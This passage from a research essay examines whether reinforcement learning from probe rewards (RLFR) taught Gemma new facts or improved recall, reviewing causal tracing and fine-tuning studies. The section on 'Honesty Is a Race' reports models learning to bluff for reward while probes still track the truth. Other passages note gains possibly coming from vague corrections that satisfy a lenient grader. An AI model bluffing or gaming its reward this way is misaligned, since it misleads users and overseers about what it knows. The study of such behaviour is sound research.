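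The 14 per cent is therefore a minimum, and the true figure cannot be worked out from the single-attempt rate of 4 per cent. If every error had a 4 per cent chance of being fixed on each attempt, 256 attempts would almost always include a successful correction. If the model always fixed the same 4 per cent of errors and never the rest, more attempts would add nothing. The rate under selection was still rising, from 12.4 per cent with 64 candidates to 13.1 with 128 and 14.0 with 256. The original model may well have written a successful correction for more than 16.5 per cent of its errors, in which case better recall would be enough to explain the gain.

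The two models also corrected different errors, since each worked on its own answers. The trained model may have stopped making some errors because they were easy to avoid, and may have made new ones instead. A direct comparison would give both models the same flagged claims to correct.

Fixing an error doesn't always produce the right fact, as with Valiant's non-existent book. In another case, the model had illustrated a medical emergency with an invented traffic accident on Interstate 95. The trained model replaced the accident with general causes of blood loss, which was safer but didn't recover a fact. In a third case, the model had described enzymes removing a phosphate from PI3P, a lipid that helps cells break down what they have engulfed. It then correctly wrote that the enzyme PI3 kinase produces PI3P. The original Gemma probably knew this standard biochemistry, so better recall is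 a more likely explanation than new knowledge.

The intervention prompt also helps the model by stating that the claim may be false, unlike an ordinary question. The trained model seems to rely heavily on this hint, since it changes nearly every flagged claim, even true ones. One example in the prompt replaces a birth year of 1980 with "between 1979 and 1981" because the exact year is uncertain. A model that follows this example will make claims that are more likely to be true without knowing more about the person.

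### Clusters in the original model's activations

In a preliminary analysis of how training changed the model's text, Prasad and colleagues ran text from both the original and the trained model through the original Gemma and recorded its activations at layer 24, halfway through the network. They reduced these activations to the five directions that account for about 70 per cent of the variation, then grouped the tokens by similarity into a tree called a dendrogram.

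In the trained model's text, each intervention formed a clear branch, with separate sub-branches for the flagged claim, the intervention and the action. When the analysis covered several interventions, their branches merged into a larger one. In the original model's text, the corresponding tokens were scattered across the tree. Prasad and colleagues suggest that one intervention primes the model to be factually precise in the next.

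If that is right, part of the improvement comes from how the model uses its knowledge. This would help explain why inline interventions reduce later errors, but it would explain less about ordinary answers, which contain no interventions.

Repeated wording could also produce the clusters. Of the 20 randomly chosen interventions in the paper, 14 begin with "actually, let me check that" and five with "now that I think about it". Similar phrases produce similar activations, whether or not the text between them is accurate. Repeating the analysis without these openings, or adding them to the original model's text, would show how much they contribute to the clusters.

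The published trees also cover only a few passages. All the activations come from the original Gemma, so the trees show how the trained model's text differs, but not how its weights or its own activations have changed. The analysis doesn't test whether altering activations makes the answers more accurate, and it doesn't track what happens to any particular fact.

### Tests that would separate the four accounts

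Prasad and colleagues report none of the four tests that would address the question most directly. The simplest would ask the model the same short factual questions before and after training, without web search, including some about facts that came up during reinforcement learning and some about facts that did not. Accuracy should rise mainly on the first group if training added new facts, and on both groups if it improved recall. Counting right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately would show whether errors fell because the model became more cautious. RLFR's general benchmarks can't replace this test, and the small drop on MMLU is not evidence that the model learned new facts.

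Another test would sample perhaps 1,000 answers per question from each model and check every answer, without using a vote or a probe. If the trained model gets more questions right on one attempt, but the original gets as many right at least once over many attempts, training has improved recall. If the trained model still gets more right over many attempts, that would be evidence that it learned new facts, though the original might know some of them but recall them too rarely to produce them in 1,000 attempts.

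Rephrased and translated questions would test how widely the model can use an answer. A model that has properly learned the painter's birth year should give 1874 when asked in French and be able to say that she turned 30 in 1904. If the improvement appears only in long English biographies, training has probably changed how the model writes biographies more than what it knows about the painter.

Causal tracing could help show whether the trained model learned a particular fact or recalls it better. A researcher disrupts the activations for the painter's name so that the model loses the answer, then restores the undisturbed activations one layer at a time and measures how much the probability of 1874 recovers. If restoring the same layers brings back 1874 in both models, and the trained model only gives it a higher final probability, the trained model probably recalls the fact better. If nothing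 in the original model favours 1874 over other years, but restoring activations in the trained model brings it back, the fact is more likely to be new. This wouldn't prove that the fact was absent from the original, because the method could miss a faint record of it.

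## What other training studies show about stored knowledge

Prasad and colleagues did not test whether RLFR added facts to Gemma's stored knowledge or only improved its recall, but other researchers have run such tests on models trained in other ways. Fel and colleagues used the most similar method, also taking rewards from a frozen model, but they trained against cheating and harmful answers, so their work offers little evidence about the facts a model has stored. The most relevant evidence comes from studies that rewarded models directly for answering factual questions.

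### Better recall of facts outside the training data

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer short questions without writing out any reasoning. A larger model compared each answer with the known one, and the reward was 1 if they matched and 0 if not. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

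| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on the known answers | Fine-tuned repeatedly on its own right answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 29.5% | 36.7% | 46.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% | 25.4% | 25.3% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% | 34.1% |

The models can't have learned the test facts from the training questions, so the gain must come from facts they had already stored or from better guessing. A lenient judge could also produce a gain, but human annotators agreed with this judge on 92 per cent of 200 answers, and it accepted no answer that they rejected.

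Yang and colleagues also drew 128 answers to each question from the models before training. Of the test questions that a model first answered wrongly, reinforcement learning fixed about 84 per cent when the right answer had appeared at least 65 times among the 128, about 52 per cent when it had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6 to 13 per cent when it had never appeared. The facts in that last group weren't necessarily new to the models. A model that gives the right answer once in a hundred attempts has a 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent, chance of missing it in all 128.

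They also ran a version of the many-answers test proposed earlier for the painter's birth year. After training, the model often succeeded as frequently with one or two attempts as it had with 16 or 32 before training. At 256 attempts, the gap between the model before and after training was much smaller. This is what we would expect if training improved recall, although lucky guesses could also narrow the gap.

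The test provides less evidence about the training questions themselves. Training only on questions that a model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts produced about 83 per cent of the full gain. Yang and colleagues believe that the models had stored these answers but rarely produced them. Yet reinforcement learning would also strengthen a lucky guess, so the models may have learned some of the training facts for the first time, though that wouldn't explain the improvement on the test questions.

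These results carry over to RLFR only in part, because the reward here relied on a known right answer and applied to the answer itself. RLFR's probes have no reference answer and score responses to earlier claims. Model size is less of an obstacle to the comparison, since Qwen2.5-14B, which is close to Gemma in size, improved from 25.2 to 41.9 per cent on Natural Questions.

Accuracy did not improve meaningfully on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions of which the three models initially answered about 4 to 5 per cent correctly. They gave too few right answers to earn many rewards. The original Gemma fixes about 4 per cent of its caught errors in one attempt, yet RLFR raised this to about 16.5 per cent. One likely reason is that probe scores vary by degree, so they can rank corrections even when none is clearly right. Another is that RLFR's grader accepts vague corrections, which SimpleQA would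 count as wrong. Some of RLFR's gain may therefore come from safer claims instead of better recall.

### Training on rare facts and testing on common ones

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, used a different method to rule out new facts. They searched large collections of text to count how often each question's subject and answer appear together. They trained the model on questions whose subject and answer never appeared together and tested it on questions whose subject and answer often did. Before training, the model had got every question in both sets wrong three times. The two sets shared no type of relation, so a model trained on questions about spouses, for example, would face no test questions about spouses.

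Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from 0 to 10.1 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 0 to 7.05 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Zhang and colleagues selected questions that the models had failed, so the models would get some right by chance on a new attempt. But fine-tuning on the same training data gave only 0.96 and 0.64 per cent, so chance probably explains little of the gain. Even after reinforcement learning, the models failed on about nine in ten of these common facts. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the text counts are only a proxy for what the models saw in their original training.

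They then varied the training method while keeping the questions the same.

| Training method for Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on test facts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the known answers | 0.96% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers drawn once from the original model | 2.40% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers redrawn as the model changes | 9.62% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers drawn once | 3.37% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers redrawn once per pass through the data | 7.69% |
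| Reinforcement learning on answers redrawn before every update | 10.1% |

RLFR's supervised fine-tuning baseline apparently used successful corrections and retractions drawn once from the original Gemma. The closest row here is at 2.40 per cent. Redrawing the examples from the current model raised that to 9.62 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the best result for reinforcement learning. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on Natural Questions, however, repeated fine-tuning on a model's own right answers achieved less than half of the gain from reinforcement learning. The results differ on how much the algorithm matters, but both studies suggest that RLFR's fine-tuned model was a weak baseline.

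Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to traversal, in which the model recalls related facts on the way to the answer. To identify medical code 57.95, for example, a model can first recall the chapter on that part of the body, then the codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and finally the replacement of a urinary catheter. On multiple-choice questions about such codes, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, scored 23.7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which does not. Telling both models to work through the hierarchy reduced the gap to 7.5 points. Such an instruction adds no facts about individual codes, so V3 must already have stored much of the knowledge it had failed to use.

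In RLFR, the model could traverse its stored knowledge to some extent before each intervention, because it writes brief reasoning first. Its ordinary answers contain no such reasoning, but recall can improve without written steps, as it did for the models in *Beyond Reasoning*.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that training may not deepen a model's reasoning even when the model writes it out. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions, and in many of the cases where only the trained model was right, it reached the answer earlier in its reasoning.

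Their results also show how a change in phrasing can look like better recall. The share of trivia answers that matched the reference exactly rose from 36.5 to 63.6 per cent. A looser measure, which extracts the answer from a longer reply, rose only from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent, so much of the larger gain came from stating answers in the expected form. The looser measure also rose on Natural Questions, from 30.7 to 34.9 per cent. The main text describes no check for facts shared between the training and test questions, so these results are weaker evidence than the other two studies provide that training added no new facts.

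### When reinforcement learning adds facts

Reinforcement learning can help teach a model new facts if the training procedure supplies them. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, gave a model documents on subjects it lacked knowledge of, including web pages written after its original training. They first fine-tuned it on questions and answers extracted from the documents. They then had the model generate more questions and answers with the documents in its context, and used these for reinforcement learning.

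If all seven attempts at an unfamiliar question were wrong, each would earn a reward of 0 and the model would learn nothing from them, so Hou and colleagues added the right answer to the group. That answer earns a reward of 1, which raises the mean to 0.125 and gives the right answer an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong one −0.125.

Earlier methods of this kind scaled the update by the model's probability of giving the added answer, which is close to zero for an unfamiliar fact, so adding the answer taught the model little. Hou and colleagues removed this factor, so the model learns the added answer much as it would in ordinary fine-tuning. Their method did substantially better than fine-tuning on questions that combine several facts or require inference, and about the same on single facts. The reinforcement learning stage therefore seems to have helped the model use the new facts more than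 it helped the model recall more of them.

RLFR has no equivalent of the added answer, so it can reward a right date only if the model writes it.

The *SE-Bench* benchmark (2026) requires a model to learn new names for functions in a programming library, such as "zwc.kocito" for the function that computes a mean. The model wrote programs with the documentation in view, then trained on them with the documentation removed. Fine-tuning taught it the new names, but with standard reinforcement learning it scored zero.

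The paper attributes the failure to clipping and negative advantages. Clipping limits how far an update can raise the probability of an unlikely token, and a new name is made of unlikely tokens. Adding negative advantages to a version that had worked made it collapse to zero. RLFR also uses negative advantages, although it limits large updates less tightly than standard clipping does. These results are a further reason to doubt that RLFR stored many new names or titles, but invented function names are an extreme case, because most corrections use words to which Gemma already assigns a fairly high probability.

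### Where models store facts after training

Experiments on activations can test more directly whether training moves or replaces what a model has stored. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared raw models with their assistant versions, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. They used a form of causal tracing. A model first processes a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and then a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France." During a further pass through the false statement, the researchers replace the activations at one layer and token with those from the true statement. They then measure

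M = log [ P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") ]

where P is the probability that the model gives to each verdict. A high M means that the replaced activations carry information about the fact.

Maps of M across all layers and tokens were nearly the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher in the Llama family. Part of this agreement arises because Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to 0 in the maps. Individual positions still differed by up to half the scale on some datasets. The maps also average over many statements, so they show where a model processes a type of fact but not whether it has gained or lost a particular one.

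Activations from the raw model nearly always worked when moved into the assistant version, but activations moved the other way often failed. Post-training had therefore kept the old representations of these facts while adding new ones. A truth probe trained on the raw Llama also worked on the assistant version, with accuracy within about 4 points of a probe trained on that version.

This makes it more plausible that RLFR left Gemma's existing facts and truth signals mostly in place, since RLFR is a narrower form of training. But these experiments used easy facts, such as which country a city is in. An obscure birth date may have a weaker representation that training can change more easily.

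Training can change a model's behaviour while leaving the underlying mechanism in place. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, as a way to reduce toxic language. According to Du and colleagues' summary, the model learned many small adjustments that bypass the components that promote toxic text, but the components themselves remained. If RLFR works similarly, Gemma could stop writing "1869" in the painter's biography while the wrong association remains, and another prompt might make it write that date again. Toxicity is a general tendency, however, so the comparison with single facts is only suggestive.

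### Worse answers without a loss of information

*Honesty Is a Race* trained its bluffing models on a logic puzzle in which they had to decide whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. A model always earned a reward b for claiming that the goal follows, even without a proof. It earned r for claiming that the goal doesn't follow, but only if it also listed every statement that does follow, which one starting model managed in 77 per cent of its attempts. If r is 1 and b is 0.96, an honest attempt on a goal that doesn't follow earns that model 0.77 on average, while a bluff earns 0.96. At this ratio, all three runs ended with at most 3 per cent honest answers on such goals.

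The researchers' probe, fixed before the training, still separated goals that follow from goals that don't in all ten models that had learned to bluff, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99. But at its original cut-off, it classified 55 to 98 per cent of the goals that don't follow as ones that do. In runs that ended honest, including some that had bluffed for a time, the same probe and cut-off were right in 91 to 99.6 per cent of cases.

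The puzzle's prompt supplies all the facts, so the probe detects something the model has worked out rather than stored. The paper also cites a closer parallel, in which fine-tuning made a model worse at saying "I don't know". Probes, including ones fitted before the fine-tuning, could still separate the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

Both cases show that a model's behavior can be a poor guide to what it has stored. After RLFR, Gemma no longer maintains true claims that the probes wrongly flag. The reward is a simpler explanation for this than a loss of knowledge, because maintaining a claim was never rewarded. The probes also still detect false claims in Gemma's text about as well as before.

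### What learning new facts does to old ones

If RLFR had taught Gemma many new facts, it might also have caused more errors on facts Gemma had already learned. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts makes it answer some familiar questions wrongly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect and looked for its cause.

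In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts that it reliably knew and 8,000 that it never got right, then tested it on other facts it had known before the training. Accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93 per cent as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training data contained only familiar facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

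Kaplan and colleagues also trained different parts of the network separately. Feed-forward layers, unlike attention layers, process each token by itself.

| Weights that training could change | New facts learned | Test facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All, with no new facts in the data | none in the data | 95.8% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
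| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

The damage depended on how closely the new facts resembled the old ones. A model that learned that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece began to make errors about real cities such as Milan. Facts about entities with random codes for names did almost no harm, even when there were a million of them. The errors therefore came from new facts interfering with old ones that had similar representations, not from a lack of capacity.

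RLFR's results show little sign of such damage. Ordinary answers contained fewer errors after training, and the 2-point drop on MMLU may come from a change in phrasing. But this doesn't prove that Gemma learned no new facts, because Kaplan and colleagues found that a model can learn new facts with little forgetting. When they penalised the model for moving away from the predictions of a frozen earlier copy, it learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty, and accuracy on the test facts fell by only about 2 points. RLFR's KL penalty is similar, so it could have prevented the same damage.

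Repeating RLFR while updating only Gemma's attention layers would help test whether the original training reduced errors by teaching the model new facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, a model restricted this way learned almost no new facts but could still learn the task. If errors in ordinary answers still fell by about 10 per cent, new facts would not be needed to explain the improvement. A smaller fall would be harder to interpret, because the restriction might also limit how well the model learns to recall facts or express doubt.
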